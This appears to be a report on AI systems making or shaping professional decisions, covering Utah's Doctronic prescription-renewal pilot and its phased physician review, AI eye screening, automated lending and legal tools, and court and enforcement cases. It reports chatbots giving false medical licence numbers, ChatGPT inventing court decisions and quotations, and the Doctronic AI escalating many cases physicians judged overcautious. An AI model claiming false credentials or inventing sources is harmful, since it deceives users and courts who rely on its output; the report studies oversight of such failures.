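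Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The two periods involved different patients, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI, so other changes could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors at a centre whose software fails would find adenomas in fewer patients than they did before the centre bought it.

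In the Nairobi clinics, the change went in the other direction. During the first study, the share of visits in which an officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The officers may have learned from the corrections, perhaps because they had to make their own decisions before the tool responded. Or they may have learned only what to write to avoid an alert. Only a test of the officers without the tool would show which happened.

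### Why professionals use or refuse AI

Trials usually ask participants to use an AI tool, but many professionals can choose not to use one at work. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and co-researchers, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States about this choice. Six worked in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health or welfare, and two in law. Their choices were influenced by their own experience, their beliefs about the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others such as patients and employers.

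Liability came up repeatedly. One interviewee from medicine noted that doctors pay for expensive malpractice insurance and did not want a system's instructions "unless they're going to take the liability away". One lawyer said the client would hold the lawyer solely responsible for any mistake, even if the software company had promised to cover the firm's losses. Professionals who expect to be held liable have a reason to ignore even good advice, which may partly explain why access to a better model so often fails to improve decisions.

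Lawyers and journalists used AI to search large collections of documents, partly because they found errors easier to spot in that task. The doctors said colleagues seldom used similar tools to search patients' histories because they were unsure what the tools added or whether the tools were safe. The interviews included only two lawyers and nobody from finance, so they can suggest explanations but not show how common each one is.

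Professionals may like a tool that does not improve their work. The health workers in Nigeria overwhelmingly found the model's feedback helpful, but the doctors who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of the clinicians in each group said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses, including the group whose AI often repeated what they had already written. A hospital that relied on a staff survey could therefore keep a tool that makes its doctors more confident without making them more accurate.

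## Systems already allowed to act: what their records show

The professionals in those trials could reject whatever the AI proposed. Regulators have also let a few systems act without a person approving each case, or have set a schedule for allowing this. The contracts, reports and results from these systems show what each regulator required first and, less often, what happened to the people affected.

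### What Utah agreed to

Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about a medicine they already take and decides whether to renew the prescription. In October 2025 the company signed an agreement with Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which takes action against people who practise without a licence, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the state's *regulatory sandbox*. In a sandbox, a regulator suspends some rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. Utah announced the pilot in January 2026.

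The state published the signed text as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Division promised that for 12 months it would not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice or for breaches of certain telehealth rules. The system also didn't have to give patients a medical record, which telehealth providers normally must do. In return, the AI could only renew prescriptions for drugs on an agreed list, and the company had to follow its safety plan. Patients kept all their rights to sue.

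Each renewal goes out under the name of a licensed physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this person as "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But the Division, which is the licensing authority, agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber if they rely on the AI and have no contact with the patient, even if thousands of renewals go out under their name unread. A patient could still sue the physician.

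### From request to renewal

The AI handles each request in five steps:

1. An outside identity service confirms who the patient is.
2. The patient photographs an old label or the pill bottle, and the AI checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The AI looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah physician takes over.
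4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working, then about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to one. The AI is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

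The original list had 192 entries, including common drugs for blood pressure, depression, diabetes and contraception, but no controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list also left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is doubtful, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant.

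A dispensing record doesn't contain test results or hospital notes, so a patient who doesn't know their kidneys have begun to fail could pass all five steps. The Office acknowledged that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still decided against requiring access to patients' medical records. Roughly a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many would have no records to share. The Office also pointed out that busy clinics often approve renewals with little review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills based on dispensing history.

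It recommended a softer rule that requires Doctronic to ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and to note the reason if they decline. This is a reasonable answer to critics who compare the AI with an ideal doctor. But an emergency refill lasts 30 days or matches the last quantity dispensed, and a pharmacist who knows the customer may notice that something is wrong. The softer rule also doesn't protect patients who decline both offers, and they may be the ones nobody has examined for years.

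### Three phases of review

Part 3C of Doctronic's safety plan reduces physicians' involvement in stages:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

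In phase 1 the AI can at most drive the decision, but from phase 2 it makes the decision, because the renewal reaches the pharmacy before a physician looks at it. A quick review afterward could still stop a patient from taking a wrong drug for long. In phase 3 most errors would go unreviewed. If the system made 100,000 renewals a year and 100 were wrong, a 5% sample would contain about five of the errors.

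The plan lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Utah's second renewal pilot does set them, for Legion Health's AI, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

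The Office has since tightened Doctronic's first phase. It originally planned to let the whole drug list advance together after 250 cases. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions, and the Office must still approve the move. If the groups match the nine drug classes on the original list, phase 1 will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions. This is an improvement, since 250 renewals made up mostly of allergy tablets would reveal little about blood thinners. However, the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, and three prescriptions for one patient provide less evidence than one each for three patients.

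### The first five months

The state released results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the main figures from the state's data sheet. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged the escalation appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31% of the time. For every 1,000 requests, the figures work out as follows:

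| What the AI did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Escalated | 280 | 193 | 87 |

Acting alone, the AI would have issued the 65 renewals that a physician wanted to hold back. Some accounts give a higher figure, 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second physician looked at the cases in which the first had asked for more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, which leaves about 22 of the 720 recommendations without any physician's support.

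The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the cases in which the first physician had objected. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, they would have found about 33 more doubtful cases. The 91% is the fairer figure for how often a single physician agrees with a renewal.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and the company wants to reach the next phase. The state has begun an independent evaluation. A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which would have limited even impartial reviewers. If ten of the 655 patients had an illness that made their drug unsafe, and the AI's questions didn't uncover it, the physicians would have approved all ten renewals and the agreement rate would still be 91%.

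According to slides from the State of Utah, physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that the AI's judgement is not unusual, but the comparison has the same limitation, because physicians reading the same incomplete notes can all be wrong. If two physicians agree on only about nine renewals in ten, a human doctor would also miss Legion's 98% pass mark, and a company could reach it most easily by choosing lenient reviewers. Legion's narrower list of drugs may produce more agreement, but a better test would have a doctor question a sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes, as the doctors in the Nigerian study did.

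About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

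By the 3/*n* rule, a clean record over so few patients cannot rule out a serious harm rate of around 1%. The physicians' review also prevented some of the harm the AI might have caused alone, and Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns of. Managed Healthcare Executive notes that the patient's usual doctor receives no alert about a renewal, though the renewal appears in the Surescripts history. A doctor who later treats the patient for a side effect may therefore never connect it with Doctronic.

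The Office also had no robust evidence of benefit at that point, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages. The case for the pilot depends on patients taking medicines they would otherwise have missed, and agreement between an AI and a physician doesn't measure that.

### The medical board's demand and the state's reply

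On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

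The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two agencies wrote that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. Their reply gives a good reason not to suspend phase 1, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when no physician will reassess the patient before the renewal goes out.

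The medical board, which licenses doctors, had no part in the vetting. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. The Office has since set up a working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

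Besides criticizing who had been consulted, Michelle Mello argued in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that there was little evidence of how the system performed before launch, and no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. She also warned that automatic renewal could remove a chance to find other illnesses, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups.

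Doctronic's application supports her first point. Its main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Treating a new sore throat is a different task from noticing that a ten-year-old prescription has become dangerous. The study also measured agreement with clinicians, so it had the same main weakness as the later pilot data.

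The state has responded to several of these complaints. It published results, started the independent evaluation, and removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a barbiturate for headaches). In its May memorandum, the Office also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician after about 90 days.

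Doctronic's terms of service had stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the disclaimer removed entirely and the cap lifted for renewals. Its current rules forbid companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and require them to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The Office could have demanded these terms more easily before patients began using the system.

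### Where the pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians were still approving every renewal seven months after the launch. The results published so far therefore come from an AI system working under physician review, although news reports often call it autonomous.

The original 12 months of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the Office now says it may grant up to two extensions. In late November, the Office's Q&A still described the pilot as running to October 2026. The Office called any continuation a decision it "has to make rather than an automatic renewal", and did not report making one.

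Meanwhile, Utah has widened the programme. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three pilots added in October, covering first prescriptions for acne, another refill service and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually operate without human review. The acne system, from Nolla Health, is allowed to diagnose only mild cases and prescribe only approved creams and gels, so a mistake is unlikely to do lasting damage.

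Each company has its own agreement, and the Office now plans to have outside evaluators examine new proposals. That is better than letting one product's permission expand automatically. But the state has moved from allowing systems to renew treatment to allowing them to start it, before publishing evidence of how patients fared in its first pilot.

### Other systems with authority to act

Several older or narrower systems are useful for comparison. The first three act without a person approving each case, while the law firm and the arbitration service still require someone's approval.

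| System | Gate before use | Who answers for errors | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | FDA authorisation after a trial with accuracy targets | The maker | Accuracy, attendance, follow-up visits |
| Automated lending | No approval of the model required | The lender, under credit law | Approvals, interest rates, defaults |
| Automated investing | Registration of the firm | The adviser | Diversification, returns |
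| AI-based law firm | Authorisation of the firm | The firm and its solicitors | Very little |
| AI arbitrator | Consent of both parties | Usually nobody | Very little |

### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't treated in time. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis of this kind without a clinician interpreting the image. A trained staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no diagnosis.

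Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. They decided in advance that it had to detect more than 85% of people with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5% of the others. An independent centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could fully analyse, the system found 173 of 198 cases (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the other 621 people (89.5%).

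This is much stronger evidence than Utah's because the researchers compared the AI's results with the actual state of the patient's eyes rather than with a doctor's opinion of the AI's notes. Clinics can also use it to estimate the harm in advance. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients with diabetes have the eye disease, the system will miss about 13 of them and refer about 95 patients who don't have it. The disease usually progresses slowly, so many of the 13 will have another chance to be diagnosed at their next yearly test if they come back.

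In a later randomised trial of screening rates, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered the AI test to 81 young people with diabetes during a clinic visit, and all of them completed it. Of the 83 in a comparison group who were referred to an eye specialist, 22% had an eye exam within six months. Of the 25 with an abnormal AI result, 16 went on to see a specialist. The system therefore compared well with the care these patients would otherwise have had, and the argument from access depends on that comparison. The trial did not establish whether the test saved anyone's sight.

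The maker accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Adoption was slow despite this protection and the trial results. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for this type of screening in a large database of US insurance claims up to mid-2023, more than five years after the FDA's decision.

### Automated lending

Lenders have much more experience letting software decide. Upstart, a US company whose models assess borrowers for banks and credit unions, reports that about nine in ten of its loans involve no human work between application and approval. Credit law still makes the lender responsible for unlawful refusals, and whoever holds a loan bears the loss if the borrower doesn't repay.

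In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Upstart in a letter that it did not intend to take action against the company's model under a particular part of fair lending law. In return, Upstart had to compare the model with a traditional one and report the results. The bureau published the results, which Upstart had produced itself, in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional one, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. In 2022 the bureau ended the arrangement at Upstart's request, because the company wanted to change its model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes. Oversight of this kind gives the public little protection if a company can leave when it becomes inconvenient.

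The best evidence on whether software makes more accurate lending decisions than people comes from an experiment by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, in which car loan applications were randomly assigned to a person or to software. Loans assessed by software earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Both are relative differences, so a default rate of 10% would fall to about 9.3%.

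These results are good for lenders but, like most loan records, they omit applicants the software wrongly refused. Lower costs also don't guarantee fairer prices. Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than equally risky white borrowers for mortgages backed by the big US housing agencies, and that the gap was about the same at online lenders as at other lenders.

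Many loans that Upstart's model approved in 2021 did worse than it had predicted, as inflation rose and government support payments ended. A lender finds this out within a year or two because borrowers miss payments. An increase in a prescription system's mistakes is less visible, so a regulator has to look for it.

### Automated investment advice

Automated advisers have managed customers' money since about 2008, although no regulator tests their algorithms first.

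Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied an Indian brokerage's automated tool, which proposed trades that customers could accept with a click. Customers who had owned only a few stocks spread their money more widely and took less risk. Those who already had diversified portfolios gained little and traded more, which raised their fees. An average across all customers would have hidden this difference.

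It is hard to say how often an automated adviser is wrong, because a portfolio's returns, even over several years, don't reliably show whether it was sound. A regulator can more easily check whether the portfolio fits what the customer told the firm. In 2021 the SEC's examination staff reported that nearly all the automated advisers they had examined received a letter listing deficiencies. Some firms asked customers too few questions to know what suited them, and some did not test whether their software's advice matched customers' objectives, even though registration had made them accountable.

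### An AI-based law firm and an AI arbitrator

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, the first firm there to provide legal services through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software writes reminders, starting at £2 each, and prepares documents for small claims cases.

Before authorising the firm, the regulator examined how it would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, which removes the risk of invented citations, and it needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors remain responsible, and the firm must carry insurance. The firm's co-founder, Philip Young, planned to check every output at first and only a sample later, much like the phases in Utah.

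Once the solicitors check only a sample of the documents, the client becomes the reviewer for most of them. A plumber chasing a £900 invoice knows whether the customer paid, so she can correct the facts, but she is less likely to notice if the letter claims the wrong rate of interest. Small debt claims are a sensible place to start because little money is at stake and the other side can contest the claim. But the firm appears to have published no error rates, and counting the debts it recovers would not reveal them, because many people pay a demand without checking whether it is correct.

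The American Arbitration Association, which provides private alternatives to court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system began with construction disputes that the parties agree to resolve using documents alone. The AI summarises each side's claims, the parties confirm or correct the summary, and the AI analyses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The association developed the system using more than 1,500 of its past construction decisions.

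Having the parties confirm the AI's summary is a useful check on its output, because they know their own case best and will notice if it leaves out an unpaid invoice. The arbitrator's signature is harder to assess as a check. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may let it drive the decision, and the association doesn't seem to have published how often its arbitrators change the result.

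A mistake here is also unusually hard to undo. A US court can set a decision aside for reasons such as corruption, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but usually not because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. US law also generally protects arbitrators and arbitration organisations from being sued over their decisions. If the AI misread a contract and the arbitrator didn't notice, a builder who lost $50,000 as a result would probably have no one to recover it from.

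## Court cases and enforcement over AI output that was acted on

AI failures that reach a judge or regulator are better documented than others, because orders and sworn statements often record who used the AI, who should have checked its output, and what happened next. In other cases, the person harmed may never learn the cause, as when a builder loses an arbitration because an AI misread a contract.

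### How invented citations get into court filings

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched a response with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. Judge Castel found that LoDuca had checked its style and grammar but had not read any of the decisions it cited.

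Avianca's lawyers soon wrote that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz had failed to find the full text of one decision, *Varghese*, but assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. He had also read in ChatGPT's output that it was real. When the judge ordered copies, the two lawyers filed excerpts of the invented decisions. A careful reader would have noticed that *Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by a different man who was refused a seat on a flight.

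Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late, so the invented cases may not have changed the result. They mainly took up the court's and the other side's time.

A firm with better safeguards made a similar mistake two years later. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), William Cranford, a lawyer at Butler Snow, drafted two motions in a prisoner's lawsuit, and his supervisor Matthew Reeves added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford corrected typos and grammar, then signed the motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that the firm had repeatedly warned its staff about AI. Reeves admitted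 that he knew the firm's policy.

Both filings were reviewed and signed, and a rule made the signers responsible for them. But both signers trusted a colleague and checked only the language, so they caught none of the invented cases. The opposing lawyers caught the errors because they had a reason to look up every case cited against their clients.

Sometimes a judge acts on an error before anyone catches it. A Georgia trial judge relied on two cases that don't exist when refusing a woman's request to reopen her divorce. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign. An appeals court set it aside in 2025. That July, two federal judges also withdrew faulty rulings and later disclosed that members of their staff had used AI in drafting them.

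### What the case counts can show

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about content invented by AI. It had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. It had 912 in late January.

In the US entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally classifies 64 of its 100 entries as involving people without lawyers and 18 as involving lawyers. It includes suspected and disputed cases.

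These counts can't be converted into error rates because nobody knows how many filings used AI. If AI-assisted filings increased tenfold while decisions about invented content increased threefold, the error rate among those filings would have fallen. The count also depends on someone noticing the error and the judge writing about it. Charlotin includes only decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and mostly those in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

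Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 US cases and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms may check AI output less because they have less time and support staff. But they also make up much of the profession, so their lawyers might be no more careless than those at large firms.

The database also contains little information about omissions. If an AI tool leaves out a precedent that would have won the case, the client may lose without anyone suspecting the tool.

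### Why heavier penalties have not ended the problem

Judges have become much harsher since *Mata*. These examples come mainly from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026):

| Date | Case | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| July 2025 | *Johnson v. Dunn* | Three lawyers publicly reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar |
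| March 2026 | *Whiting v. City of Athens* | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's fees |
| March 2026 | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | $110,204 in penalties and fees, after the judge had permanently dismissed the claims |
| June 2026 | *Lnu v. Blanche* | $2,500 each for two lawyers, and a six-month suspension from that court |
| June 2026 | *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | Two lawyers, on opposite sides, barred from the district for two years |

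The court in *Whiting* did not determine whether AI had produced the fake citations. It chose higher fines because "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate", as LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reported.

Most lawyers in the database received much lighter treatment. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than $1, and the median payment is $3,000. Suppose a lawyer saves $600 of time by not checking the citations in a filing. If a $3,000 payment were the only penalty, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay were above 20%. With a payment of $110,000, a chance of about 0.5% would be enough. Damage to a lawyer's reputation strengthens the case for checking, but only for lawyers who realise they are taking a risk.

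Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". That was easier to believe in early 2023 than it is now, but too many lawyers still don't understand the technology's limits, said Scott Schlegel, a judge on an American Bar Association task force on AI, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*.

Lawyers who check AI output may use a method that can't find the errors. A California lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* used ChatGPT to improve his drafts, then checked them for mistakes with other AI tools. Even so, 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were invented. Most of the cases he cited were real, so confirming that each case existed would also have missed most of the invented quotations.

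Products made for lawyers also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study of legal research tools that retrieve real documents. In 2024 tests, those tools gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers. Current tools may be better, but in April 2026 an appeals court penalised a lawyer whose research tool had produced three invented quotations.

Expertise in AI policy doesn't guarantee an accurate filing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

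A signature on a filing shows that someone accepts responsibility for it, but not what they read. Courts could require the signer to attach the passage supporting each citation, which would force someone to open the case. Filing systems could also reject citations that match no known decision. That would stop the crudest errors, including those made by people without lawyers, who are the largest group in the database and the least able to check citations. It would not catch filings that misrepresent a real case.

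Penalties can also fall on the client. In March 2026 Nebraska's supreme court struck out the brief in a client's divorce appeal because it cited fictitious authorities, and dismissed the appeal. The lawyer faced disciplinary proceedings.

### Software that ends or denies care

Patients' lawsuits rarely concern a doctor who followed bad AI advice. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, reviewed database entries for ten US lawsuits, two of which were listed twice, and 19 reports of harm involving AI in healthcare. Nine of the lawsuits concerned clinical decisions, and in all nine someone other than the patient's physician had used the tool, usually an insurer or a state agency. Twelve of the reported harms concerned clinical decisions, and in nine of those someone other than the patient's physician had used the tool.

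None of the lawsuits or reports involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI, but that doesn't show that physicians use AI safely. A patient harmed by a doctor's wrong diagnosis may never learn that software suggested it, whereas insurers notify patients by letter when they stop paying. Mansi and Riedl also searched only for publicly documented cases up to 2024, before many doctors used language models, and they say their selection is not representative.

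One of the suits began after Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care in a nursing facility after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more. The family paid about $150,000 for his care over the next year, until he died. In their complaint, they blame nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need such care, and allege that the company pressed staff to keep close to the program's estimates. UnitedHealth says the program only guides care and that medical directors decide on coverage, so the two sides dispute whether the output drove the decision or only advised the people making it.

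The complaint also alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would stand without review. We can't assume that 90% of those were wrong too, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An insurer or regulator could estimate how many were wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample of the denials nobody appealed.

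In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. The judge did not decide whether the program had caused wrongful denials.

A suit against Cigna concerns a simpler program, PxDx, which compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna covers for it. According to the complaint, doctors then signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, denying more than 300,000 claims in two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna says the program speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not use AI. In March 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to continue.

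If the allegation is true, the doctors could not have caught an error that was visible only in the file. Neither suit appears to have reached a final judgment on how much the software determined the denials. A settlement could leave that question unanswered, since companies often settle without admitting anything or publishing their records.

Suits against state agencies have produced clearer findings. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours they depended on. Lawyers who examined the system found that it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had reduced some people's care. A nurse assessed each person but could not override the algorithm's hours. A court stopped the state from using the system because the state had not given proper public notice of the change, not because of the error.

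Mansi and Riedl found that courts often stopped government systems sooner than private ones because the government systems' decisions violated the rights of vulnerable people. Judges also ordered states to return to their earlier methods. Arkansas would probably have found its error earlier if it had run the algorithm on past cases and asked nurses to explain the largest cuts before any took effect.

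### Chatbots that claim to have a licence

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot service, in May 2026. A state task force had spent several months looking for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that a false medical licence number was a key part of the state's case.

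Reporters at Spotlight PA then ran a similar test on other companion and role-playing services. They chose a ready-made doctor character or described one, listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. When they asked for a licence number, chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania number. The test shows that the problem extended beyond one company, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users see such claims, because the reporters were trying to elicit them.

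Companies can easily stop chatbots from claiming to hold a medical licence. Because no chatbot holds one, software can block every such claim without judging whether the medical advice is right. This would remove a false reason to trust the advice, but the same chatbot character could still give the same diagnosis. The state can also prove the false claim without finding a patient who was harmed, which makes it easier to enforce the law before anyone is harmed.

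Other states are using older laws in this way. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which found that regulators mostly accept AI as an aid to professionals but are scrutinising products sold as replacements for them.

Claims about accuracy can lead to enforcement too. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures.

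### Suits over legal advice from chatbots

In March 2026 the US arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. According to the complaint, a woman had settled a claim for disability benefits, then began to doubt her lawyer's advice. She showed ChatGPT a letter from him, and its reply encouraged her doubts. She dismissed him and used ChatGPT to prepare a series of filings to reopen the case, one of which cited a decision that doesn't exist. Nippon wants OpenAI to pay the cost of responding to the filings. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

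If the complaint is accurate, no professional checked ChatGPT's output before the woman acted on it, because she had dismissed the one person who could have. The settlement had already ended her claim, and a lawyer would probably have told her how hard it would be to reopen. But the insurer that filed the suit was her opponent and has no reason to mention any good advice ChatGPT gave her. We also can't tell from the insurer's legal costs whether she was worse off.

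The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. Under an order finalised in 2025, the company paid $193,000 and may not claim that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. The order effectively makes testing a condition for advertising the product as a lawyer's equal, but a company that makes no such claim can still sell the same output untested.

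### Loans and investments

Enforcement over AI in finance has mostly concerned lenders' and advisers' own models, and there seems to be no comparable public case yet over investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had not tested its lending models for unfair effects. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for the decision. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

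The lender could have found the effect of the college default rate by comparing refusal rates between groups before using the model. A single refusal would not have revealed it, as with the discriminatory system in the European Commission's experiment.

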